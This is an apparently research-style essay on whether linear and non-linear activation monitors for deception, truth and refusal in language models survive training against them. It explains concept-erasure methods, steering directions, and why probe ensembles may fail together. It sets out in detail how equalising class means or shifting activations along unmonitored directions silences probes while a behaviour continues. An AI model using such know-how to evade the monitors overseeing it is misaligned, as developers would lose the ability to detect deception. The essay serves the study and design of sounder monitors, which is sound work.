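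It takes many rounds because each one removes the classifier's weight vector, and the theorem requires removing the mean difference. Suppose the class means differ by d = (2, 2), and within each class the coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 4. Marks and Tegmark prove that for normally distributed classes with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹d. Here that is (2, 0.5), which points the same way as (4, 1). The probe gives less weight to the second coordinate because it is noisier. Removing the component of d along (4, 1) leaves

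(2, 2) − (10/17) × (4, 1) = (−0.35, 1.41)

About half the length of the mean difference remains, and a new classifier can use it. The table compares this edit with two that do equalise the means, for normally distributed classes of equal size.

| Edit | Activations move along | Mean difference left | AUROC of a new linear probe | Mean squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No movement | (2, 2) | 0.94 | 0 |
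| One round of INLP | (4, 1) | (−0.35, 1.41) | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| Projection along the mean difference | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 3.6 |

INLP and LEACE both set the old probe's score to the same value for every activation, so the edited activations end up on the same hyperplane (a line in two dimensions). INLP moves each activation there by the shortest shift, which is along the probe's weight vector. LEACE uses a longer shift, parallel to the difference between the class means, and only a shift in that direction makes the means equal. The smallest edit that disables a linear probe therefore usually leaves a concept that a newly trained linear probe can detect. The exception is when the mean difference points along the old probe's weights, for instance because the activations vary equally in all directions.

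A second round of INLP would finish erasing the concept in this example, but only by removing the one remaining dimension and everything else it encodes. In larger spaces, INLP also removes other information, but over many rounds. Belrose and colleagues found that after 20 rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the 18 part-of-speech tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

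Ravfogel and colleagues used support vector machines in their rounds of INLP, and these classifiers miss the difference between the class means for another reason. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a support vector machine maximizes the gap between two classes, so its weights depend mostly on the points at the edges. Interior points hardly affect the weights, although they make up most of the mean. Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead projected along the difference between the class means. One projection was enough to guard gender in the GloVe vectors, where INLP needed 10 to 15.

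In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) found the directions to remove by treating erasure as a game. One side chooses a projection that removes a given number of directions to maximize a linear probe's loss, while the other chooses the probe's weights to minimize it. The game is hard to solve because the set of exact projections isn't convex, so their method, R-LACE, also allows matrices that shrink a direction without removing it completely. It then alternates gradient steps for the two sides.

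They compared R-LACE with INLP on BERT's activations for the same kind of biographies. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

| Edit to BERT's activations | Accuracy at predicting gender | Accuracy at predicting profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |

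In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions because INLP needed many rounds to remove it from the GloVe vectors. R-LACE later neutralised gender in the same vectors by removing a single direction. The number of INLP rounds is therefore a poor guide to how many directions an eraser has to remove, for deception or any other concept.

An edit that equalises the means also defeats a monitor built from INLP's classifiers, even though their perpendicular weight vectors may make them look like independent safeguards. In the worked example, the two rounds give probes along (4, 1) and (−1, 4). Both detect the concept only through their components along (2, 2), so removing that direction makes both useless. Perpendicular weights do increase the shift needed to stop a fixed set of probes from detecting the concept, but they don't protect against this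 edit.

### What equal means leave visible

In the worked example, the two classes have distributions with the same shape and different means. Once LEACE equalises the means, the distributions are identical, and no monitor, linear or nonlinear, can tell the classes apart. Real classes can also differ in other ways, so a nonlinear monitor may still be able to separate them after erasure.

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.5 can still be useful at a low false positive rate. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for both classes, but with a standard deviation of 1 for benign text and 3 for harmful text. A random harmful text is as likely to score below a random benign one as above it, so the AUROC is 0.5. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign texts but about 22% of harmful ones, because the harmful scores are more spread out.

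This monitor misses harmful texts with very low scores. Adding a second probe with weights −w and flagging a text when either probe fires catches harmful texts in both tails. With thresholds at 2.58 and −2.58 to keep false positives at 1%, the pair catches 39% of harmful texts. Ranking texts by the absolute value of the score gives an AUROC of 0.80, which ranking by the signed score along any single direction cannot achieve.

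Averaging the raw scores of the same two probes would give zero for every text, and once the means are equal, an average of a thousand linear probes is no better than one. A subspace monitor can respond to differences that no weighted sum detects, but it has to learn them. If a developer fits each probe separately by logistic regression on the erased activations, every probe will be constant, and so will a polytope built from them. The developer has to fit the probes together, with a loss that accounts for how the monitor combines them.

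For a polytope monitor to work, the harmful scores must also be more spread out than the benign ones. If the standard deviation is 3 for benign scores and 1 for harmful scores, the harmful scores lie in the middle of the benign ones, and the monitor would flag mostly benign text. Flagging the scores closest to zero instead gives an AUROC of 0.80, but catches only 3% of harmful texts at a 1% false positive rate.

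A single linear score may still work well when both classes have the same mean. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear guardedness limits the expected convex loss, whereas AUROC measures how a score ranks pairs of examples. Suppose every benign text scores 0, while 90% of harmful texts score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both classes average 0, but a threshold of 0.5 catches 90% of harmful texts with no false alarms, and the AUROC is 0.9. Logistic regression fitted on these scores would return a constant, because the rare large errors would outweigh the frequent small gains. A developer who checks only a newly fitted probe could therefore conclude that no linear monitor works, even though an old one still catches most harmful texts.

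There can also be differences within subgroups. Suppose that three quarters of deceptive texts are about finance and the rest are about medicine, and that for honest texts the proportions are reversed. Let finance lower a score by 2 and medicine raise it by 2, while deception adds 1 and honesty subtracts 1. Both classes then have a mean score of 0:

| | Finance | Medicine | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
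| Deceptive text | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Honest text | −3 | 1 | 0 |

Within each topic, a threshold separates deceptive from honest texts perfectly, so a monitor that identifies the topic from the text could use −2 for finance and 2 for medicine.

He and colleagues found such differences in practice. They applied LEACE to the outputs of four image models for 85 pairs of facial attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as sensitive and the other as the permitted use of the data. In all four models, classifiers could still detect the sensitive attribute among images with the same value of the permitted one. They also proved that when two such attributes are associated, the only way to equalise the means both overall and within each group is to remove all linear information about the permitted attribute. These results are a reason to test a monitor within each topic or type of task as well as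 on a pooled dataset.

They add that the guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the edit. An optimally fitted logistic-regression probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data by construction, so this result doesn't show how well a probe would do on new data, where the class means may differ slightly.

### Monitors with curved boundaries

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the theorem to monitors whose scores are polynomials in the activation's coordinates. Quadratic monitors can use squares and products of coordinates, so they include monitors that measure squared distance from typical benign activations. A concept is hidden from every quadratic monitor only if the classes have equal covariances as well as equal means. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the standard deviations would have to match too.

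For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, equal means impose 4,096 conditions, and equal covariances add about 8.4 million more. If the monitor uses only ten known directions, there are just 10 means and 55 variances and covariances to match. Training therefore has to meet far fewer conditions against a frozen quadratic monitor in a small subspace than the full theorem requires. The number of conditions doesn't measure difficulty, though, because one change to the weights can affect many of them together.

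Kernel methods allow a wider range of curved boundaries. A kernel measures the similarity between two activations, and using one amounts to fitting a linear classifier on many new features computed from the coordinates. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied the R-LACE game to such features to erase gender from GloVe vectors. They then trained a small network to produce edited word vectors that matched the result, and tried to recover gender from these with various classifiers. Before the edit, every kernel classifier was more than 99% accurate.

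| Classifier used to recover gender | Accuracy after erasure with the same kernel and settings | Accuracy after erasure with a different kernel or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 93–96% |
| Laplace | 75% | 89–94% |
| Network with one hidden layer | Not applicable | 97% |

Protection against one non-linear classifier hardly carried over to others. Just changing the settings of a polynomial kernel restored 98% accuracy. Combining several kernels in the erasure didn't help against the small network, which recovered gender with 97% accuracy every time. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that changing the kernel or its settings changes the features, so a concept removed from one set of features can remain in another.

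This favours keeping several kinds of non-linear monitor, because defeating one may leave the others working. However, the evidence comes from one concept in fixed word vectors, and later erasure methods have done better. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced the accuracy of non-linear probes to nearly random, although the concept became harder to recover only as the edit removed more dimensions. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) also report protection against non-linear classifiers, but the erasure made the activations less useful for other purposes. This loss was smaller for more capable models, whose activations separate different kinds of information better. If the same is true of deception, hiding it from non-linear monitors may do less damage to other uses of the activations as models improve.

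Guarantees that cover non-linear classifiers are harder to get. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of earlier non-linear methods as limited and derives its own from two requirements. The edited activations must be independent of the concept, and the original activations must be recoverable from the edited ones and the concept's value. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated. They note that, in the worst case, activations could hold the concept in encrypted form, which neither an eraser nor a monitor could find.

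### What training would have to achieve

To erase a concept, a researcher calculates class means and covariances from labelled activations and applies the resulting formula while the model's weights stay fixed. Training against a monitor instead rewards the model for low scores from particular probes. The theorem of Belrose and colleagues gives the condition that training would have to meet to defeat every linear monitor at a layer, but it doesn't imply that training will meet it.

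There is little reason to expect equal means with a frozen probe. The penalty disappears once the probe's scores are low enough, and the INLP example shows that this can happen while half the mean difference remains. Refitting the probe during training penalizes the remaining difference, but even that may not produce linear guardedness.

In their 2022 work on R-LACE, Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict professions from biographies while a second classifier learned to predict gender from its activations. They reversed that classifier's gradient so that BERT's weights changed to make gender harder to predict. By the end of training, the classifier was close to chance, but new probes still recovered gender with over 99% accuracy, compared with 97% after ordinary fine-tuning. This held whether the classifier used in training was linear or a small network. On the same task, removing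 a single direction with R-LACE was enough to hide gender from every linear probe, but gradient descent did not remove that direction. BERT is much smaller than current language models, and gender is easy to infer from a biography, so the result shows only that a concept may not have been erased even when the classifier used in training can no longer predict it.

Even if training did equalise the means at one layer, the concept could reappear at the next. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero. Doing this to the scores with standard deviations of 1 and 3 gives the two classes means of 0.40 and 1.20, so a linear probe works again. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply LEACE at every layer in turn. They suggest building such constraints into training, but leave open whether gradient descent would satisfy them while still encoding the concept in a completely non-linear way. If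 it did, every linear monitor would fail, but a subspace monitor sensitive to differences in spread might still detect the concept.

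## Whether a concept lies along one direction or many

Removing one direction is enough to hide a two-class concept from every linear probe at a layer. Yet researchers have reported nearly a hundred deception directions in a single model, a two-dimensional subspace for truth, and five-dimensional sets of directions that control refusal. These results can all be right, because "how many directions" can mean how many predict the concept (scores along them separate positive from negative examples), how many change the model's behaviour when a researcher alters activations along them, or how many a probe needs to keep working on new kinds of data.

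When a model is trained against a monitor, it matters whether later layers use the monitored direction, because a direction can predict deception very well even if they barely use it. Steering experiments give some evidence about which directions the model depends on.

### Directions that predict deception

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked six models from the Qwen 2.5 family to argue for either a correct or an incorrect answer to a question. Two of the models had been adapted for reasoning by DeepSeek. The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on the activations at the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probe's accuracy was below 70% for the smallest models, about 80% for the ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and about 90% for the larger reasoning model.

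INLP, which repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction, yielded 20 deception directions in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in both the larger reasoning model and the 14-billion-parameter model.

This is consistent with the theorem that removing one direction is enough, because INLP removes each probe's weight vector, not the mean difference. If the weight vector has a cosine of c with the mean difference, the round shortens the difference to √(1 − c²) of its previous length. If c is the same in every round, INLP takes 21 rounds to shorten the mean difference to 5% of its original length when c is 0.5, and 93 rounds when c is 0.25. A single mean difference could therefore produce counts as far apart as those of Boxo and colleagues, if the probes in the larger models were less closely aligned with it. Weaker alignment would be unsurprising, since activations in larger models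 have more coordinates that a probe can use to cancel unrelated variation.

The count shows that many perpendicular probes can each predict the label, but the model may make no use of many of their directions. A hundred perpendicular probes could not all lie in the space spanned by the few dozen directions to which Shafran and Geva found the output most sensitive. Boxo and colleagues did not alter activations along their directions to test which ones the model uses. They also caution that a model may not be deceiving anyone when it argues for a wrong answer because a prompt told it to.

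### Truth has a different direction in negated statements

A concept can also have a different mean difference in each context. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found this by comparing affirmative statements with negated ones such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". In models from the Gemma and Llama families, true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One component depends only on whether the statement is true. The other also depends on whether it is true, but its sign reverses for negated statements.

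In the made-up numbers below, the polarity-dependent component is twice as large as the general one. A difference-of-means probe fitted only on affirmative statements then has weights proportional to (1, 2).

| Statement | General component | Polarity-dependent component | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
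| True, negated | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The probe with weights (1, 2) gets every negated statement wrong. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports almost the same result in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

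Truth therefore occupies two dimensions in these experiments, but a monitor needs only one to detect it. The detector that Bürger and colleagues built on the general direction classified simple statements with about 95% accuracy. Its reported accuracy on more realistic lies ranges from 82% to 95% across versions of the work.

The second dimension could still be useful when a model is trained against the monitor. If training removed the general component, true and false statements would have the same mean, and no linear probe fitted on an even mixture of affirmative and negated statements would work. The polarity-dependent component would still separate true from false statements within each polarity. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) repeated the experiment on statements about cities and reports a further perpendicular direction in Llama-2 that encodes polarity itself. A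 monitor could multiply the component along that direction by the polarity-dependent one, which would give a positive number for true statements of both kinds. A product isn't a weighted sum, so this would be a subspace monitor. To defeat it, training would have to remove one of those two components as well as the general one.

The general direction may itself combine several features. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the direction was an elementary feature of the model or a combination of others. The reply was that the experiments could not rule out a combination, although the direction had worked on new topics and in more realistic scenarios. If it is a combination, training could lower the monitor's score by shifting whichever component feature the model depends on least.

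The number of directions also depends on the model and the layer. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth directions for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" are opposite in Llama-2-13B but shared in Llama-2-70B. In the 13B model, the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations are opposite in early layers, then become perpendicular, and align in later layers. A developer may therefore be able to choose a layer where a single direction works for both the statements and their negations.

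Vicidomini argues that a model also represents truth along more directions when it has less knowledge. On 45 pairs of common facts, the main direction of difference between true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.938, and a logistic-regression probe had 0.989. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. But logistic regression also scores activations along a single direction, so the wider gap shows that the main direction of difference was a poor choice for the mixed data, not that one direction was too few.

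### Directions that change behaviour

Most of the evidence from steering concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

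This shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, but leaves open whether others would do as well.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that other directions also control refusal. They looked for concept cones, which are sets of directions that all control refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions in which no coefficient is negative, because a negative coefficient would push against refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. However, as the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions they sampled from the cones had only a weak effect, especially in small models.

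Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions need not act independently. When they removed one refusal direction from the activations, the component along a perpendicular direction shrank in later layers. The two directions don't overlap at any one layer, but the non-linear layers in between can make one depend on the other. They therefore call two directions representationally independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately meet this condition, each with less effect on refusal than the one before. Removing several of them together had more effect than removing one, which they take as evidence of separate mechanisms.

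Two perpendicular probes may be less of a safeguard than they appear. If both depend on the same earlier computation, a single change to the weights there could lower both scores. Checking the probes for representational independence would be a better test than measuring the angle between them. However, that test shows what happens when someone removes a direction from a fixed model, and training can change the model in many other ways.

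### How many dimensions refusal needs

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling et al., 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour, both when adding directions and when removing them. For refusals of harmful requests, this number was one in both models tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and using more dimensions brought little or no improvement. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions with comparable effects, in line with the findings on concept cones.

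*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion while studying a different problem. Steering a model towards an unrelated behaviour can weaken its refusals. Removing the steering vector's component along one refusal direction prevented this in most settings. Removing more dimensions interfered with the intended behaviour without making the model meaningfully safer.

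Refusals for other reasons look less simple. Wang, Miehling and colleagues also studied models that refused ordinary questions because they were prompted to refuse everything. Even five dimensions did not reliably control these refusals. Removing the directions had little effect in Llama and made the text incoherent in Qwen. The extraction may have found the wrong directions, so this doesn't establish that the behaviour needs more than five. It used activations from the end of complete responses, which may reflect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

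*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones. It took substantially more principal components to account for 80% of the variance in activations for the mistaken refusals. The number of components measures how varied the activations are, and that variety might come from the topics of the requests. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reports that one direction does not fully account for refusal in larger Qwen 3 models, although steering along the lower-ranked directions had little clear effect.

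In the most detailed comparison, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, typical cosines between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect. At the strength they chose for this model, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for harmful requests and 93% for harmless ones. The effects of the directions can't differ much when the model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues describe the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones at weaker strengths.

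The form of the refusal did differ. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, while steering along the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Adding either the direction for missing-knowledge refusals or the one for safety refusals generally increased refusals, but the model gave a different kind of reason in each case.

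Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The 11 categories shared a small core of features, and each also had features tied to a particular style or subject. After the direction for safety refusals was removed, the model still refused about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities, so the shared core does not account for all refusals.

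Directions this similar would add little to an ensemble. If eleven probes have weight vectors with a pairwise cosine of 0.5 and all fire equally on a harmful text, then by the formula for K probes, silencing all of them takes a shift only 35% longer than silencing one.

### Several steering directions can feed one decision

A model can have a cone of steering directions for a behaviour that depends on only one direction. Suppose the behaviour occurs whenever the sum of two components of the activation exceeds 3. If an ordinary text has the activation (1, 1), adding 2 to either component raises the sum to 4 and triggers the behaviour. Adding a large enough nonnegative combination of the two also triggers it, so these steering directions form a two-dimensional cone. If another text has the activation (2, 2), it triggers the behaviour, and removing either component lowers the sum to 2 and stops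 it. Both components therefore pass the steering tests, although later layers use only their sum.

This matters when a developer chooses what to monitor. For each of three possible monitors, the table shows the shortest shift that stops it from flagging the activation (2, 2). Probes on single components flag values above 1, and the probe on the sum of the components flags values above 3.

| Monitor | Shortest silencing shift | Sum afterwards | Behaviour |
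|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the first component | (−1, 0) | 3 | Stops |
| Probe on the sum | (−½, −½) | 3 | Stops |
| One probe per component, flagging when either fires | (−1, −1) | 2 | Stops |

The shortest shift that stops each monitor from firing also stops the behaviour, but training that also rewards the behaviour favours a shift that preserves it. Against the probe on the first component, training can shift the activation by (−1, 1), to (1, 3). The probe then no longer fires, but the sum is still 4 and the behaviour continues. No such shift exists for the other two monitors, because any shift that stops either of them from firing lowers the sum to 3 or less.

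A steering test on a single direction therefore can't establish that a monitor along it is hard to evade. It shows that moving along the direction affects the behaviour, but the model may be able to compensate along another one. A developer can prevent this by matching the probe's weights to the combination that later layers use. The developer can also monitor every component that feeds the decision, but this causes more false alarms. In the example, the pair of probes flags an activation of (2, 0), although its sum is too low to trigger the behaviour. Both remedies rely on the later layers staying the same during training.

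It is also unclear how much of the evidence on refusal applies to deception. A single direction could plausibly control refusal because developers train chat models to refuse and refusals often begin with the same few words, whereas deception can take many forms.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared directions that predict truth in many domains with directions that predict it in only one. They used a version of INLP that first removes directions fitted on all domains together, then fits new ones on each domain separately. They steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters along both kinds of direction and measured the difference in log-probability between correct and wrong answers to factual questions. On average, the domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

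Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be good enough for monitoring even if they play no part in making the model's output truthful. That may be right for a fixed model, but training against the monitor would easily shift such a direction. Steering along the general direction had a slightly larger effect than steering along the domain-specific ones, although the effect was unhelpful. If the general direction didn't affect the output, steering along it would have changed almost nothing. Ying and colleagues offer a likelier explanation for the result, that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

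### Directions that carry over to new data

When a probe fails on new data, the concept can appear to have many unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including definitions, empirical facts and events in fiction. Each probe worked well on the other types. But the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's, and on statements the model makes when prompted to pretend to be dishonest.

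A single linear probe trained on all the domains together nevertheless performed about as well on each as the best individual probe. One direction therefore covered every kind of lie they tested, but finding it required examples of every kind. This is little help against a form of deception for which nobody has collected examples yet, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may evade even broadly trained detectors.

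They also found that the angle between two probes poorly predicts whether one will work on the other's data. The cosine of that angle accounted for 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a cosine that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it accounted for 98%. This weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions, so two probes can point in very different directions and still give almost the same scores. Counting a concept's directions by the angles between probes can therefore overstate how many there are.

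Ordinary training can also change which directions transfer. Probes trained on factual and similar kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the versions trained as chat assistants, the AUROC was 0.62 for the model with 70 billion parameters and 0.59 for the one with 8 billion. No monitor was part of that training, so a frozen monitor can get worse at detecting some kinds of deception even without any pressure to evade it.

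Yoo and Skapars restricted their probe to a few principal components to test whether it would transfer better from role-played deception to three other datasets. One dataset was easy, and an ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 0.874 on it. Of the two harder datasets, one covered reports that conceal insider trading, and the other covered sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

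Their search repeatedly added whichever of the 100 leading components most improved AUROC on the test domain. It selected an average of 8 components for the easy dataset, 15 for insider trading reports and 14 for sandbagging. The probe's weights came only from the role-played data, but the search needed labelled test examples, so the result is an estimate of what a good choice of components could achieve. A developer facing an unknown kind of deception would not have those examples and could not reproduce the result.

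Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no such labels. A language model described each component using the training texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and a language-model judge rated how likely the component was to generalise. The probe used the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs.

| Test set | AUROC with no selection | Components chosen with labelled test data | Components chosen by the judge |
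|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

Choosing components with labelled data raised AUROC by 0.22 and 0.23. The judge recovered 78% of that gain for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging, where the probe remained weak.

Simpler rules did not find the useful components. Choosing the same number of components by highest variance worked far less well on the two harder datasets. Choosing those with the largest weights in the original probe worked no better than using all the activations, which suggests that the probe had relied mainly on features specific to the role-played texts. Even the components that best separated honest from deceptive texts in the test domain were unreliable when the weights came from the training data, and they scored below chance on sandbagging.

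The selected probe is still linear, so these gains come from a better direction and not from using several. They could also make the monitor harder to evade. If a probe gives weight to a surface feature, such as the formality of a text, training can easily lower the score by making the model less formal while it continues to deceive. Removing that weight prevents this.

However, a component that transfers well may still have no effect on what the model does. Yoo and Skapars chose components by their effect on detection and did not test whether altering them changed the model's behaviour. Training against a monitor also differs from moving to a new dataset, because it shifts activations specifically in ways that lower the monitor's score. Shafran and Geva's causal probes use only directions that affect the output, but they have not been tested on new kinds of deception. A developer could keep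 only components that both transfer and affect the output, though there may be few of them.

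## Whether the monitors in an ensemble fail together

A developer who can't tell in advance which direction will hold up can fit several monitors and combine them. The argument that the combination will withstand training has three premises:

1. The members make different errors.
2. A change to the model that silences one member therefore leaves others firing.
3. Silencing all of them costs more in performance than it saves in penalties.

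Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers and from reward models, where researchers have tested ensembles for longer than they have tested probes.

### Different weights and different errors

Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes on separate subsets of their data, and the probes' weight vectors had an average cosine of 0.25. If all ten fire equally, the formula for K probes implies that silencing them all takes a shift 1.75 times as long as silencing one.

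Some of this variety probably comes from small samples. Each probe had 500 examples for more than a thousand weights, so many different weight vectors would have fitted its data. By contrast, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that truth probes fitted on the same four datasets in 30 fine-tuned versions of one model had a cosine of about 0.97 with the original model's probe. The comparison is loose because the models and concepts differ, but it suggests that the low cosine between the toxicity probes is due more to their different training examples than to the model representing toxicity in ten separate ways.

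Even chance variety helps against some changes. Suppose each weight vector combines a direction that all the probes share with a part of its own, perpendicular to everything else, so that any two have a cosine of 0.25. If a harmful activation scores m on every probe, the shortest shift that silences one probe lowers the others by only 0.25m. When the shift has to silence more probes, their individual parts largely cancel and the shared direction dominates. The same geometry then gives the effect on a held-out probe of the same kind:

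| Number of probes the shift silences | Fall in a held-out probe's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 10 | 77% |
| Limit as the number grows | 100% |

Training against a larger ensemble therefore makes held-out probes of the same kind less useful as a check. Training against the direction the probes share is what the developer wants if the behaviour depends on that direction. Otherwise, the ensemble and the held-out probes can all stop detecting the behaviour while it continues.

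### Changes that fool more than one model

Researchers have studied shared failures for longer in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for mutually perpendicular changes to images of handwritten digits that fooled one network, and counted how many also fooled a second. They then sampled random changes from the space that these directions span.

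| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the first | Directions that also fool the second | Sampled changes that fool the first | Sampled changes that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

A classifier that reads only one direction can be fooled along 25 perpendicular directions, so the 25 shared directions are not necessarily 25 separate weaknesses. Suppose changes may be up to five times as long as the shortest shift that silences a linear probe. A change of the maximum length then silences the probe if a fifth of its length points against the probe's weights, and a lemma that Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues prove implies that 25 perpendicular changes can meet that condition. The share of directions that transfers is more informative than the count. It was 56% for the fully connected pair and 15%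 for the convolutional pair, although most sampled changes fooled the second network even in the convolutional pair.

The networks' decision boundaries also lay close together. On average, an image had to move 1.64 units to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 units from the first in the same direction. A change about 20% longer than needed to cross the first boundary would therefore often cross both. Training penalties that push activations past a probe's threshold can overshoot in a similar way.

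Linear probes at one layer can easily fail together, because they all rely on a difference in average score between the classes, and that difference disappears when the classes have the same mean activation. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, shifting inputs along the difference between the class means fools any accurate linear classifier. They also found that such shifts can fool more complex models.

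They also constructed a counterexample, a modified set of digit images on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. Models therefore do not always fail together. In this example, they failed separately because their boundaries had different shapes, a difference that adding a second linear probe to the first would not provide.

### Ensembles of weak defences

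He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors of altered images and flagged an image if any of them fired. One detector examined the image, another used activations inside the classifier, and the third estimated how unusual the activations in the last hidden layer were. The average change needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which was still too small for a person to notice.

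They also measured how often images made to fool one detector fooled another:

| Images made to fool | Fooled the image detector | Fooled the activation detector | Fooled the last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Activation detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The last-layer detector contributed little, because images that fooled either of the others nearly always fooled it too. Images that fooled the last-layer detector fooled the others much less often, so a developer who tested transfer only from that detector would have thought the three were fairly independent. An ensemble of probes needs transfer tests from each probe to every other.

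Defences designed to work together did not do much better. One such defence compared the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified versions of it. On handwritten digits, defeating the combination required a change to the image only 23% larger than defeating its strongest component alone.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the original papers had already tested their defence against attacks designed for it. Three of the thirteen defences were ensembles. Accuracy on altered images fell from a reported 57% to under 5% for the first, from 48% to zero for the second, and to 1.5% for the third. The second ensemble's accuracy fell to zero even though its training had explicitly rewarded its members for making different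 predictions.

The second ensemble looked stronger than it was partly because the original tests stopped before the optimisation converged. Similarly, if a monitor ensemble stays accurate through a short fine-tuning run, the run may have ended too early for the model to learn to evade it.

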